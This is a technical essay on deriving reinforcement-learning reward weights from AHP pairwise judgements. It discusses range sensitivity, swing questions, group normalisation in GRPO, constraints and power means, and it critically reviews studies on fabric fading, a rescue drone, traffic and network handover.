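A scores 0.047 higher than B when the range is 0 to 100 parcels, but B scores 0.024 higher when the range is 0 to 300. They tie when the top of the range is about 178 parcels.

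This is because one more parcel per hour raises the reward by w_T divided by the width of the range, which is 0.0027 with the narrow range and 0.0009 with the wide one. A designer who widened the range but wanted each parcel to count the same would have to triple the weight of throughput relative to the other metrics. T/E would rise from 2 to 6, and T/M would rise from 4 to 12, which is off Saaty's scale. S/T would fall from 2 to 2/3, so throughput would now be judged more important than safety. The revised judgements would still express the same opinion as the original six. As in the earlier example of a misjudged safety range, the consistency ratio cannot detect a mismatch between judgements and ranges.

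### Do people allow for the range?

Decision analysts have warned for decades that a measure's importance depends on the range over which it varies. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, say that asking how much someone prefers one measure to another is "an inadequately defined question". Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, quotes Ralph Keeney's 1992 book, which calls insensitivity to these ranges "the most common critical mistake".

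People might avoid the mistake if they automatically gave a metric more weight when its range was wider. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little. The study's index of adjustment is 0 if people do not adjust at all and 1 if they adjust as much as the theory requires. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the average was 0.34. If the robot's designer made a third of the required adjustment after widening the throughput range, T/E would rise from 2 to about 3.3 instead of 6, and B would still narrowly win.

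The wording of the question strongly affects how much people adjust their weights to the range of each attribute. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, asked people to weigh salary against holidays when comparing jobs. Salaries always ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, while holidays ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. People who assigned importance weights directly hardly responded to the wider range and scored 0.12 on the index. People who compared the two ranges with each other, or adjusted one salary until two jobs were equally good, scored between 0.62 and 0.78. AHP questions about general importance are more like Fischer's direct weighting than the other two methods, so a designer should expect the same problem.

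Safety judgements may be especially prone to it. In a survey Baron describes, people said they would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented 4. Someone who answers like this is probably expressing how much safety matters in general.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, tested the critics' argument and found that people barely adjusted their weights when the range changed. A plausible explanation is that people already have a realistic range in mind and see no reason to abandon it just because an analyst has changed the options. If so, importance judgements do have a meaning, but it depends on an unstated range.

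Monat builds on this explanation and proposes changing the ranges instead of the questions. In one example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest gets 10 points for price and the most expensive gets 0, the cheapest wins easily, although the most expensive is better on everything else and costs only $200 more. Monat would set the ends of the price scale at the best and worst values the buyer can imagine, so that a $200 difference barely changes the score. Under this proposal, ordinary importance weights should be enough.

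For the robot, this would favour the range of 0 to 100 parcels if the designer has never seen a robot deliver more than about 100. This is a sensible way to choose a range, but Monat also objects that asking about the ranges as well would count them twice, which is not convincing. Widening a range makes each parcel add less to the score, so the designer must also increase the weight to keep the value of a parcel the same. Asking about the range also takes little effort, and it protects against the designer having imagined a different one.

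### Asking about swings

The standard remedy is to ask about the swing, the improvement from the worst value of a metric to the best. The designer imagines a robot that performs at its worst on every metric and decides which single metric to raise to its best value. The remaining questions compare swings in pairs. Instead of asking how much more important throughput is than energy, the form might read:

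*How much more valuable is a rise from 0 to 100 parcels per hour than a fall from 300 to 100 watt-hours per hour?*

An answer of 2 goes into the comparison matrix as T/E = 2, and the AHP's calculations do not change. The designer must choose the ranges before answering, and must answer again if the ranges change.

The weights imply exchange rates that the designer can check. With these ranges, a parcel per hour is worth 0.267/100 and a watt-hour per hour is worth 0.133/200, so one parcel is worth four watt-hours. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off the same way, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. If the designer would not use four extra watt-hours to deliver one more parcel, the judgement or the range is wrong. That question is much easier to consider than whether throughput is twice as important as energy.

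Such checks matter because the reward function applies these trade-offs whether or not the designer intended them. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, point out that weights mean different things in different methods. In the AHP, they usually represent each criterion's contribution to the total value, whereas in value theory they represent how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. The weights in a reward function's weighted sum always have the second meaning.

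Swing questions have problems too. Parnell and Trainor found that their students said they understood swings but went back to judging importance when a measure seemed familiar. Sun and colleagues had 336 people choose between apartments using trade-off questions, in which a person adjusts one attribute until two options are equally attractive. The weights depended on whether the questions used the most or the least important attribute as the reference, and using both reduced the bias. A designer can take a similar precaution by comparing every swing with both the largest and the smallest. The AHP's full list of pairs already includes these comparisons.

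Choosing a linear normalisation formula is also a judgement, because it means that going from 0 to 10 parcels per hour adds as much to the score as going from 90 to 100. If the warehouse can only process 70 parcels per hour, the designer should make the score level off above that rate. The designer also has to decide how to score values outside the range. If the program caps scores at 1, a robot that delivers 120 parcels per hour scores no higher than one that delivers 100.

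### Ranges that the algorithm chooses

Some training algorithms normalise rewards themselves, which can undo the designer's choice of ranges. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used to train language models, has the model produce several responses to the same prompt. It adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

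*Decomposer* (2026), on a model that turns music into computer programs, explains that a reward component that varies a lot can dominate the total even if the others have substantial weights. *SAW* (2026) describes a different problem, called reward collapse. Suppose a group has two responses, scored on two criteria worth 1 point each. If one response meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. After normalisation, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases, so the model gets no extra credit for meeting the second criterion.

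A variant from 2026, called GDPO, normalises each component within the group before applying the weights:

A = w₁(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − μₙ)/σₙ

Here μ_i and σ_i are the group's average and standard deviation for component i. The algorithm then rescales the results across the whole batch. *What to Edit Next* (2026) uses this approach with five rewards and groups of eight to train a system that suggests image edits. If all eight samples have the same score on a component, that component contributes nothing.

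For weights that come from swing judgements, normalising within the group has the same flaw as the price scale in Monat's example. Suppose a group contains only two runs of the warehouse robot, which match policies A and B except that A now delivers 51 parcels per hour to B's 50. With the fixed range of 0 to 100, B scores 0.057 higher, since one parcel hardly matters. Normalisation within the group turns every difference, however small, into +1 and −1. A then gains 0.267 for throughput and loses 0.133 for energy and 0.067 for smoothness, so its advantage is +0.067 and training encourages it. Larger groups make such extreme cases rarer, but a component on which the runs barely differ still gets as much spread as one on which they differ widely.

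Normalising each component makes sense when the scales are arbitrary, as with the outputs of several learned reward models. *MO-GRPO* (2025) does this to stop differences in scale from unbalancing the objectives. A designer who has fixed the ranges and judged the swings has already dealt with scale, and needs an algorithm that keeps the ratios between the weights. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps these ratios because it leaves the weighted total unchanged and changes only the divisor.

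### When no weights select the compromise

Even with the right ranges, a weighted sum can't select every policy. Suppose three policies have returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two metrics. If the first metric has weight w and the second 1 − w, the policies score w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of w selects the third policy, a compromise between the other two. As w rises from 0 to 1, the agent switches abruptly from one extreme to the other at 0.5. If the compromise returned (0.55, 0.55), any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

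Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state the general rule. When the best available trade-offs are plotted as a curve, a weighted sum can reach only the points on the curve's convex envelope, so it misses any part that bends inwards. In their example, the best solution to a constrained problem lies in the middle of the curve, and they prove that every fixed coefficient leads to one end or the other.

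Such curves arise when pursuing one goal interferes with another. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, use a small model in which effort on each goal reduces the other by multiplication. When the interference is at its strongest, the results are

f₀ = b₀(1 − b₁) and f₁ = b₁(1 − b₀)

where b₀ and b₁ are the efforts. Full effort on one goal gives (1, 0), while half effort on both gives only (0.25, 0.25). A weighted sum then abandons one of the goals, even with equal weights.

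This may not matter if the designer can mix policies. If the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide which of the two extreme policies to follow that day, its average returns are (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both metrics. Mixing policies fills in the inward bend of the curve, so the weighted sum misses nothing valuable for a designer who cares only about long-run averages. But at equal weights, both extremes and all their mixtures score 0.5, so the designer has to choose the proportions separately.

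Averages are often not enough. If the metrics are safety and throughput, the coin makes the robot deliver nothing on some days and endanger people on others. A fleet in which half the robots follow each policy has the same problem. The worse of the two scores each day is always 0 under the mixture and 0.45 under the compromise. If the designer wants every day to be acceptable, the compromise is the better policy, but a weighted sum of the returns can't represent that requirement.

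### Replacing a weight with a limit

Safety has the largest weight in the robot's reward, but handling more parcels can still make up for lower safety. A fall of 0.1 in the safety score lowers the reward by 0.053, and 20 more parcels per hour raise it by 0.053, so the two cancel out. Doubling the safety weight would only raise the number of extra parcels needed to 40 per hour. If the designer thinks no number of parcels justifies a safety score below a certain level, safety needs a limit instead of a weight.

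Ramirez and colleagues argue that non-negotiable requirements should be set as limits. Besides the inward bend, they object that a coefficient sets how much of one metric is traded for another, not the level either reaches, so finding a coefficient that produces the required level takes trial and error. In one of their examples, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a coefficient that achieved this took seven full training runs, while a method that used the limit directly took one. They also object that coefficients weaken accountability, because lowering one looks like ordinary tuning, while anyone can see that a limit of two near-collisions per day has been raised to five.

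A common way to enforce a limit is to let the algorithm adjust the coefficient. Suppose c is the average number of near-collisions per day and the limit is 2. The reward subtracts λc, and after each round of training the program updates λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(c − 2))

With a step size η of 0.01, a robot that averages 5 near-collisions raises λ by 0.03, so training puts more emphasis on avoiding them. A robot that averages 1 lowers λ by 0.01, so training can concentrate more on the other metrics. This is called the Lagrangian method. The designer still has to choose η, which affects how well the method reaches the limit but doesn't change the limit itself. Ramirez and colleagues found that the method reached a 70% target in a classification task with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, while none of the fixed coefficients they tried reached it. The method also found the right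 solution to their problem with the inward bend, but only with an extra mechanism to damp the changes in λ.

The other judgements still hold when the designer takes safety out of the weighted sum. Because these judgements are consistent, throughput, energy and smoothness keep their ratios, and their weights become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The limit of 9 on Saaty's scale also becomes less of a problem, because the designer no longer has to say how many times more important safety is than smoothness.

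Limits do not suit every metric. Ramirez and colleagues exempt soft preferences, quantities where more is better but no particular level is essential. Smoothness is probably one. They also concede that problems with limits can be hard to solve, and that a system that respects a limit in training may break it on new data. The designer must also decide what the limit applies to, because a limit on the average allows some very bad days if enough good days offset them.

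A reward function needs to give the agent a goal as well as limits. A second 3GPP draft separates performance targets, which shape the reward, from performance constraints, which the agent must also respect. It warns that an agent given only constraints may learn just to avoid violating them. The warehouse robot could do this by staying in its charging station. A metric can have both a limit and a weight. For example, the designer might allow at most two near-collisions per day and still give a small reward for having fewer.

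### Combining scores without adding them

A weighted sum lets a high score on one metric make up for any low score on another. El Mabsout and colleagues want to restrict this without fixing a limit for each metric. Their method, Fulfillment Priority Logic (FPL), starts with a score between 0 and 1 for how far the agent fulfils each objective, and combines the scores with a power mean:

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

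When p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores have more influence. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as p approaches minus infinity it becomes the lowest score. FPL uses values of p at or below 0 for objectives that the agent should fulfil together. The policies with returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1) then score 0, and the compromise scores highest, at 0.45.

El Mabsout and colleagues prove that a combined score of y guarantees a minimum for every metric:

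lowest score ≥ (n(y^p − 1) + 1)^(1/p)

They illustrate it with two objectives, p = −2 and a combined score of 0.9, and give the minimum as 0.38. But the formula gives 0.82 for a combined score of 0.9, and 0.38 for a score of 0.5. The guarantee is most useful at middling scores like 0.5. An ordinary average of 0.9 already guarantees at least 0.8 on both objectives, but an average of 0.5 guarantees nothing, because the scores could be 1 and 0.

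In FPL, the designer expresses priorities without weights, by raising the score of a less urgent objective before combining it with the others. With an offset of δ between 0 and 1, a score of x becomes (x + δ)/(1 + δ). If smoothness has an offset of 1, its score of 0.3 under policy A becomes 0.65, so training focuses first on objectives with lower scores. The order in which the designer combines objectives also affects their influence. At p = 0, combining throughput with energy and then combining the result with safety gives safety as much influence as the other two together. These priorities are easy to state in words, but no simple formula converts a judgement such as T/E = 2 into an offset.

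A weighted geometric mean would keep the AHP weights:

x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

Under this formula, policy A beats policy B by about 4%, whether the throughput range ends at 100 or at 300. Only the ratio of the two scores matters, and A's 90 parcels are 1.8 times B's 50 on either range. However, the result now depends heavily on the bottom of the range. If the designer moved it from 0 to 40 parcels, A's throughput score would be 5 times B's. The judgements also change meaning. T/E = 2 now means that a 1% rise in the throughput score makes up for a fall of about 2% in the energy score, so the designer would have to answer questions about percentages.

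Formulas like these should not be applied to the reward at each step. If the robot delivers a parcel every ten steps, its throughput score is 0 on the other nine, and a geometric mean would make the whole reward 0 on those steps however safely the robot drove. El Mabsout and colleagues therefore apply FPL to long-run values. For each objective, the agent estimates the discounted sum of future scores and multiplies it by 1 − γ to return it to the range 0 to 1. The program then combines these estimates, so the agent can accept a temporary loss on one objective if it improves the overall result later.

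The disadvantage is that the designer can no longer use any standard algorithm, because the agent has to learn a separate value for each objective. El Mabsout and colleagues wrote a new algorithm to do this. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* that comparisons between behaviours can express some goals that no scalar reward can, but that existing methods for learning from such comparisons are inefficient in long tasks. For the warehouse robot, the designer could avoid most of these complications by setting a limit on near-collisions and using a weighted sum of the other three metrics, provided they do not object to trading parcels, energy and smoothness against one another.

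## What happened where the method was tried?

Two studies, one on fading fabric and the other on a rescue drone, trained an agent on a reward whose weights came from AHP, as the Ericsson patent application proposes. Both report that their agents did better than the alternatives, but neither trained an agent with equal or hand-set weights for comparison, so the results don't show that judging the metrics in pairs helped. The other studies that combine AHP with machine learning use it for different purposes, such as suggesting actions to a beginner.

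### Matching the colour of a fabric

He, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Multi-Criteria Decision Support System for Textile Manufacturing*, wanted to find the right settings for fading dyed fabric with ozone gas, a treatment that gives denim its worn look. The fabric should match a target sample on four metrics: depth of colour, lightness, the position between green and red, and the position between blue and yellow. Combining experts' judgement with their own experience, they filled in this comparison matrix:

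| | Depth | Lightness | Green–red | Blue–yellow | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.556 |
| Lightness | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.249 |
| Green–red | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.114 |
| Blue–yellow | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.081 |

The published weights are correct and come from the geometric mean of each row. The entries in the depth row multiply to 75, whose fourth root is 2.943, and the other rows give 1.316, 0.604 and 0.427. Dividing each root by their sum of 5.29 gives the weights in the last column. The eigenvector method would change only the green–red weight, by about 0.001. The consistency ratio (CR) of 0.039 is also correct, and is below Saaty's stricter limit of 0.08 for four items.

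The agent controls the water content, temperature, acidity and duration of the treatment. At each step it can raise, lower or keep each setting, which makes 81 possible actions. Four random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees, predict the colour that each combination of settings would produce, so the agent never fades any real fabric. The forests learned from measurements of 129 earlier samples.

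The weights enter the reward through the distance between the predicted colour and the target:

D = w₁|x₁ − t₁| + w₂|x₂ − t₂| + w₃|x₃ − t₃| + w₄|x₄ − t₄|

Here x_i is the predicted value of a metric and t_i is its target. The reward for a step is D before the step minus D after it, so the agent is rewarded for moving closer to the target. Suppose a step moves depth one unit closer to its target but moves the blue–yellow value six units further from its own. The reward is 0.556 − 6 × 0.081 = 0.07, which is positive, so the agent learns to favour that step.

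That exchange rate is probably not what the experts meant, because the formula uses each metric in its own units, without normalisation. Across the study's five target samples, depth runs from 0.41 to 2.45, while the blue–yellow value runs from −70.79 to −38.17. Moving each metric across its full range changes D by 1.13 for depth and by 2.64 for blue–yellow. The experts judged depth five times as important as blue–yellow, yet blue–yellow can affect the reward more than twice as much, and the CR of 0.039 does not reflect this reversal. Five samples are only a rough guide to the ranges, but the reversal is too large to depend on the exact ranges chosen.

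He, Tran and colleagues trained the agent with a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the return from each action. For comparison they used ordinary Q-learning, which keeps the estimates in a table, with the same reward. The remaining errors for the five targets were:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
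| Q-learning | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 1.28 | 1.76 |

The network did better every time, but on the first three targets its lead was at most 0.07. The forests' average prediction errors come to about 0.43 under the same error formula, so those three differences are unlikely to show up in real fabric. More importantly, the table compares only the two learning algorithms. Both agents used the same AHP weights, and so does the error formula, so the network would look equally good if the weights were wrong.

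The task is also a poor test of weights. If some combination of settings matches the target on all four metrics, D is zero there for any positive weights, so the choice of weights doesn't change the answer. Weights matter only when an exact match is impossible and the agent has to choose which metric to miss. The remaining error on the fifth target was 0.22, so the weights could make little difference.

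### A rescue drone with four sets of weights

Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez (2024), in *Human-Centric Aware UAV Trajectory Planning in Search and Rescue Missions*, trained a simulated drone to bring food to a survivor of a disaster. Its reward is a weighted sum of four terms, for time, energy, avoiding obstacles and human preference, meaning that the drone should not come too close to the survivor or approach too fast. The weights depend on where the drone is:

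| | Time | Energy | Obstacles | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from both | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Near both | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Near survivor only | 0.136 | 0.191 | 0.042 | 0.631 |
| Near obstacle only | 0.103 | 0.137 | 0.724 | 0.035 |

They print neither the comparison matrices nor any consistency ratio (CR). The first two rows match what a perfectly consistent matrix would give if every answer were 1, 5 or 1/5, but many different matrices could have produced the other two.

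Using separate weights for each situation makes the questions easier to answer. Few people could say how much more important a survivor's comfort is than saving energy in general, but the answer is fairly clear when a drone is 3 metres from someone's head. However, the drone can influence its own weights by moving. The time penalty is 0.417 per second in open air but only 0.083 near both an obstacle and the survivor, so the drone is penalised least for delay where delay is most unwelcome. Its high success rate suggests that it did not exploit this much.

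The formulas for the four terms raise a more serious doubt. The energy term is the remaining charge divided by the charge already used, which is 9 when the battery is 90% full and 1 when it is half full. The obstacle term is e to the power of minus the distance, so it can't exceed 1. With the battery at 90% near an obstacle, energy adds 0.137 × 9 = 1.23 to the reward, while the obstacle term adds at most 0.724, even though its weight is five times as large. As printed, the obstacle term also grows as the drone gets closer to the obstacle, so a minus sign is probably missing. A separate penalty for collisions may still have kept the drone safe.

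In tests with 15 randomly placed obstacles, the drone did better than agents trained with two standard algorithms, TD3 and its predecessor DDPG. When people stood next to obstacles, it completed 85.3% of missions, compared with 76.9% for TD3 and 54.6% for DDPG, and its collision rate was 8.1%, compared with 15.8% and 33.5%. In the version without human factors, it had a smaller lead over TD3, completing 92.7% of missions compared with 88.4%. Its paths were slightly longer than TD3's.

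Success and collisions are better measures than the textile study's because they do not depend on the weights. However, the drone differed from the TD3 agent in two ways. It used the AHP weights, and it also had a new method of choosing which past experiences to learn from, which favours those from situations like the current one. Both changes should help most when people and obstacles are close together, so the larger lead there could come from either.

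Of the two studies, only the drone study consulted the public. Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez based the comparison matrices partly on an online survey of 150 people, who saw videos of drones with masculine, feminine, dog-like or neutral designs. The respondents rated how much they trusted each drone, how comfortable they felt near it and how they would react to different speeds. Nobody asked them whether comfort matters more than speed of delivery, so the researchers had to turn the ratings into importance judgements themselves. A hungry survivor might well weigh comfort against speed differently from someone filling in a survey at home.

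### What changing the weights does

Neither study varied its weights, so neither can show how much the choice of weights affects behaviour. A study of self-driving cars, unrelated to AHP, does show this. In *Multi-Agent Decision-Making Modes in Uncertain Interactive Traffic Scenarios*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) simulated a three-lane motorway where the agent has to get 15 autonomous cars to an exit among human drivers. They chose the weights by hand, after trying several sets and looking at the results.

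The reward has four parts, for completing the task, efficiency, comfort and safety. Each part has a reward and a penalty, and a second set of weights determines how much the rewards count compared with the penalties. The table shows four of the combinations tried. It gives averages per test run, with speed in metres per second.

| Task / efficiency / comfort / safety | Rewards : penalties | Collisions | Emergency braking | Speed | Autonomous cars at exit (of 15) | Human drivers at exit (of 10) |
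|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.60 | 0.60 : 0.40 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 20.9 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.70 : 0.30 | 0.23 | 2.8 | 21.4 | 15 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 / 0.35 / 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.75 : 0.25 | 0.33 | 4.4 | 21.6 | 15 | 9.6 |
| 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.60 : 0.40 | 1.37 | 7.8 | 21.7 | 15 | 9.7 |

(The original table seems to have the last two headings swapped, since it would otherwise have 15 of 10 human drivers reaching the exit.)

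Collisions rise about fortyfold and emergency braking fourfold between the first row and the last, while average speed increases by only 4%. The cautious cars are safer but often miss the exit. The second row looks like the best compromise of the four, which a designer would have struggled to predict from the weights alone.

Small changes had much less reliable effects. In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues compared a "conservative" set of weights, with 0.35 for safety, and an "aggressive" set, with 0.25. They trained agents with each set, using two algorithms and two ratios of rewards to penalties. They conclude that the aggressive weights with larger rewards had the highest collision rate. This was true with the first algorithm, but with the second, the same combination had the second-lowest rate. The rates are consistent with each agent having zero to six collisions in 30 test runs,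 so chance could easily explain the difference.

The labels on the weights are also misleading. The penalty of 60,000 for a collision belongs to the task part of the reward, and the safety part covers only the time gaps between cars. In the last row of the table, the weighted collision penalty is 0.4 × 0.4 × 60,000 = 9,600, four times as large as in the first row. The cars still crashed far more often, presumably because the rewards for speed and reaching the exit had also grown and the incentive to keep a gap had shrunk. A designer who answered AHP questions about "safety" and "task completion" would have been judging different things from those the weights control.

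### When AHP guides actions instead of rewards

The oldest of these studies, *Reinforcement Learning Agents with Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2004), does not change the reward. Katayama, Koshiishi and Narihisa wanted to address the random behaviour of new agents, which is impractical outside a simulation. They added an AHP module that contains what a person would already know about reaching the goal, so that the agent takes promising actions more often from the start. They tested it on a pursuit problem, in which agents chase a target on a grid, with a learning method called Profit Sharing. The agents with AHP learned faster at the beginning than those without it, and in the end they were at least as good.

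This comparison isolates the effect of the added knowledge, because both cases used the same learning method. It does not show that AHP supplies that knowledge better than a few simple rules would. Using importance judgements for this purpose is also less risky than putting them in the reward. If the judgements are wrong, the agent wastes time on bad actions but can still learn from its rewards that they are bad. If the weights in the reward itself are wrong, the agent has no way to correct them.

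AHP has probably had a similar role in mobile network handovers, which pass a moving phone from one base station to another. A 2019 scheme by Goyal and Kaushal combines AHP and Q-learning with TOPSIS, a method that ranks options by how close they come to an ideal one. Such combinations normally use the AHP weights to rank the available networks, so the weights help choose the action.

### When learning changes the judgements

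In *RL+AHP*, Deb, Majhi and colleagues (2026) reverse the relationship between AHP and reinforcement learning. Their system decides whether a phone should connect through a 4G mast, a 5G mast or another device nearby. It uses AHP to rank these options by data rate, reliability, latency (delay) and jitter (variation in the delay), then combines the ranking with each option's signal strength. The researchers supply a starting matrix for each type of traffic. For broadband, they treat data rate as twice as important as reliability, five times as important as latency and ten times as important as jitter, which gives it a weight of 0.55.

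A learning program called a multi-armed bandit then replaces these judgements. This simple form of reinforcement learning repeatedly picks an option, here a complete set of six judgements, and observes the reward. After each choice, the phone connects and the system measures the quality of the connection. The program becomes more likely to pick judgements that led to good connections. An inconsistent set of judgements gets a fixed penalty.

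This process keeps the judgements that worked, whether or not anyone agrees that they describe what matters. The payoff already defines what matters, and it counts the four metrics equally. For each of the six pairs of metrics, it adds one score for each metric in the pair, so every metric appears three times. The types of traffic differ only in the thresholds used for the scores. Broadband's starting matrix gives strong priority to data rate, but the payoff that is supposed to improve the matrix does not.

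The consistency check is also unreliable. The largest eigenvalue of a comparison matrix can't be less than the number of items, but Deb and colleagues print values such as 3.98 and 3.64 for four metrics, which produce negative CRs. Some of this is due to rounding. With exact fractions, the broadband matrix has an eigenvalue of 4.004 and a CR of about 0.002, well below the 0.1 limit. The matrix that compares the reliability of the three connections has a worse error. It scores 4G at 0.5 against 5G, and 5G at 0.6 against 4G, so each is rated less reliable than the other. Deb and colleagues accept this matrix because its printed CR, −0.57, is less than 0.1. If the learning program uses the same calculation, it may fail to penalise inconsistent matrices.

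In simulations, the system raised data rates for broadband by up to 33% over the best of three other methods. For networks of many small devices, it cut latency by about 44%, but with lower data rates and more errors. With fewer than six metrics, it also needed less computing than deep reinforcement learning. The simulations did not compare it with AHP using fixed weights, although the same group had already built such a system. The results therefore can't show whether the learned judgements work better than the researchers' own.

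The method in *Decision making in dynamic environments* (Kamps and Jassemi-Zargani, 2021) has no agent, actions or reward, although the paper's abstract speaks of applying reinforcement learning to AHP. The method estimates how threatening an aircraft is from seven cues, such as speed, altitude and range. When all the cues are known, AHP weights combine them into a threat score. When some are missing, a program adjusts the weights and a few other parameters by gradient descent, in small steps that bring the score as close as possible to the one AHP would have given with complete information.

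The adjustment raised the share of simulated aircraft scored within 0.1 of their full AHP score from 37% to 55%, averaged over the possible combinations of missing cues. When only the range was known, the share rose from 12% to 46%. These figures measure how well the program imitates AHP, not whether AHP is right about the aircraft. There is reason to doubt the AHP scores here, because the published weights don't match the comparison matrix. The matrix makes altitude the most important of three cues about proximity and range the least important, with weights of 0.54 and 0.16, but the published list gives 0.54 to range and 0.30 to altitude. Either the matrix or the list has the wrong labels. The matrix has a CR of less than 0.01, but a consistency check can't detect a mistake made after the weights are calculated, and the program would learn to reproduce that mistake.

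### Did the importance judgements help?

| Study | What AHP supplies | Who judged | Compared with | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, Tran and colleagues | Reward weights | Experts and the researchers | Q-learning with the same weights | Colour error, using the same weights |
| Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez | Reward weights for each situation | The researchers, partly from a survey | Two other algorithms | Success, collisions, reward |
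| Katayama and colleagues | Early actions | The researchers | The same learner without AHP | Speed of learning, final performance |
| Deb and colleagues | A ranking of connections | The researchers, then a program | Three other selection methods | Data rate, latency, errors, jitter, handovers |
| Kamps and Jassemi-Zargani | The score to imitate | The researchers, from a ranking of cues in a US Navy study | AHP without the missing cues | Agreement with full AHP |

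The two studies in the table that set rewards show that an agent can learn from a reward with AHP weights, which was never much in doubt. Neither study examined the main question, which is whether the agent behaves more as people want than it would have with equal weights.

Evaluating an agent with the same weights that trained it can even favour the wrong policy if those weights contain a mistake. The warehouse designer's reversed judgement gave throughput, energy and smoothness equal weights of 0.143. With these weights, the gentler policy B scores 0.271 on the three metrics and the faster policy A scores 0.229, so training would favour B and the evaluation would also rank it higher. With the weights the designer intended, A scores higher, at 0.313 to B's 0.267.

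A fair test would train the same algorithm several times with AHP weights, with equal weights and with weights set by hand by a designer. The people who gave the judgements, or those affected by the agent, would then compare the resulting behaviour without knowing which weights produced it. *REMOR* (2025), on training a language model to write peer reviews, sets up part of this comparison by defining one reward with equal weights and another with weights derived from human preferences.

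The textile study could provide such a test with little extra work. Its four settings allow only 4 × 11 × 14 × 60 = 36,960 combinations, not many more than the 25,000 steps for which the agent trained on each target. Without reinforcement learning, a program could calculate the predicted colour for every combination and pick the best one under each set of weights. Where the weights led to different settings, the experts could fade a piece of fabric with each and judge by eye which was closest to the target.

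## What happens when the weights are wrong?

The reversed judgement of throughput against smoothness (T/M) changes which policy training is likely to favour. The warehouse robot's fast policy A beats its gentler policy B by 0.047 with the intended weights, but loses by 0.043 with the faulty geometric-mean weights. Under the intended weights, running B instead of A is as bad as losing 17 or 18 parcels an hour.

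Many other wrong answers would have made no difference, and some of the worst reward errors have nothing to do with weights.

### How far off can a judgement be?

Policies A and B are equally safe. A scores 0.4 higher on throughput, 0.2 lower on energy and 0.5 lower on smoothness, so its lead over B is

0.4w_T − 0.2w_E − 0.5w_M

A wins whenever the weights keep this sum positive, however wrong they are. The table shows A's lead when only T/M varies and the designer's other five judgements are right.

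| T/M | 9 | 4 (intended) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead over B | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.002 | −0.021 | −0.043 |

An answer of 1 is wrong by a factor of 4, but policy A still wins narrowly. The policies tie at an answer of about 0.95, so policy B wins at 1/2, the next step down the scale. The automatic repair that stopped at 0.94 would leave the two policies almost tied.

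The designer can also work out how large an error in the weights must be before it can put B ahead of A. A's lead shrinks fastest when weight moves from throughput, where A is furthest ahead, to smoothness, where A is furthest behind. Every 0.01 moved this way lowers the lead by 0.009, so erasing the lead takes a shift of 0.052. That shift changes the weights by about 0.10 in total, counting both the loss and the gain, and no smaller total change can put B ahead. The reversed judgement moved the weights by about 0.25 in total. Correcting it to 2 instead of 4 left an error of 0.07, which is too small to put B ahead.

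An error in the weights that barely crosses the switching point changes the robot's behaviour a great deal, but the robot's score under the intended weights drops only slightly, because the two policies score almost the same there. If every metric is scored from 0 to 1 and training finds the best policy, this drop cannot exceed the total change in the weights. A large drop must therefore come from a large error in the weights or an error of another kind.

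Some changes to a reward leave the order of the policies unchanged. One is multiplying every weight by ten. Another is adding a term of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, φ is any score for the agent's situation, s is the situation before the action and s′ is the one after it. For example, the robot could earn a little for getting closer to the delivery point and lose the same amount, apart from discounting, for moving away. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give such changes as the reason two rewards with different numbers can lead to the same best policy.

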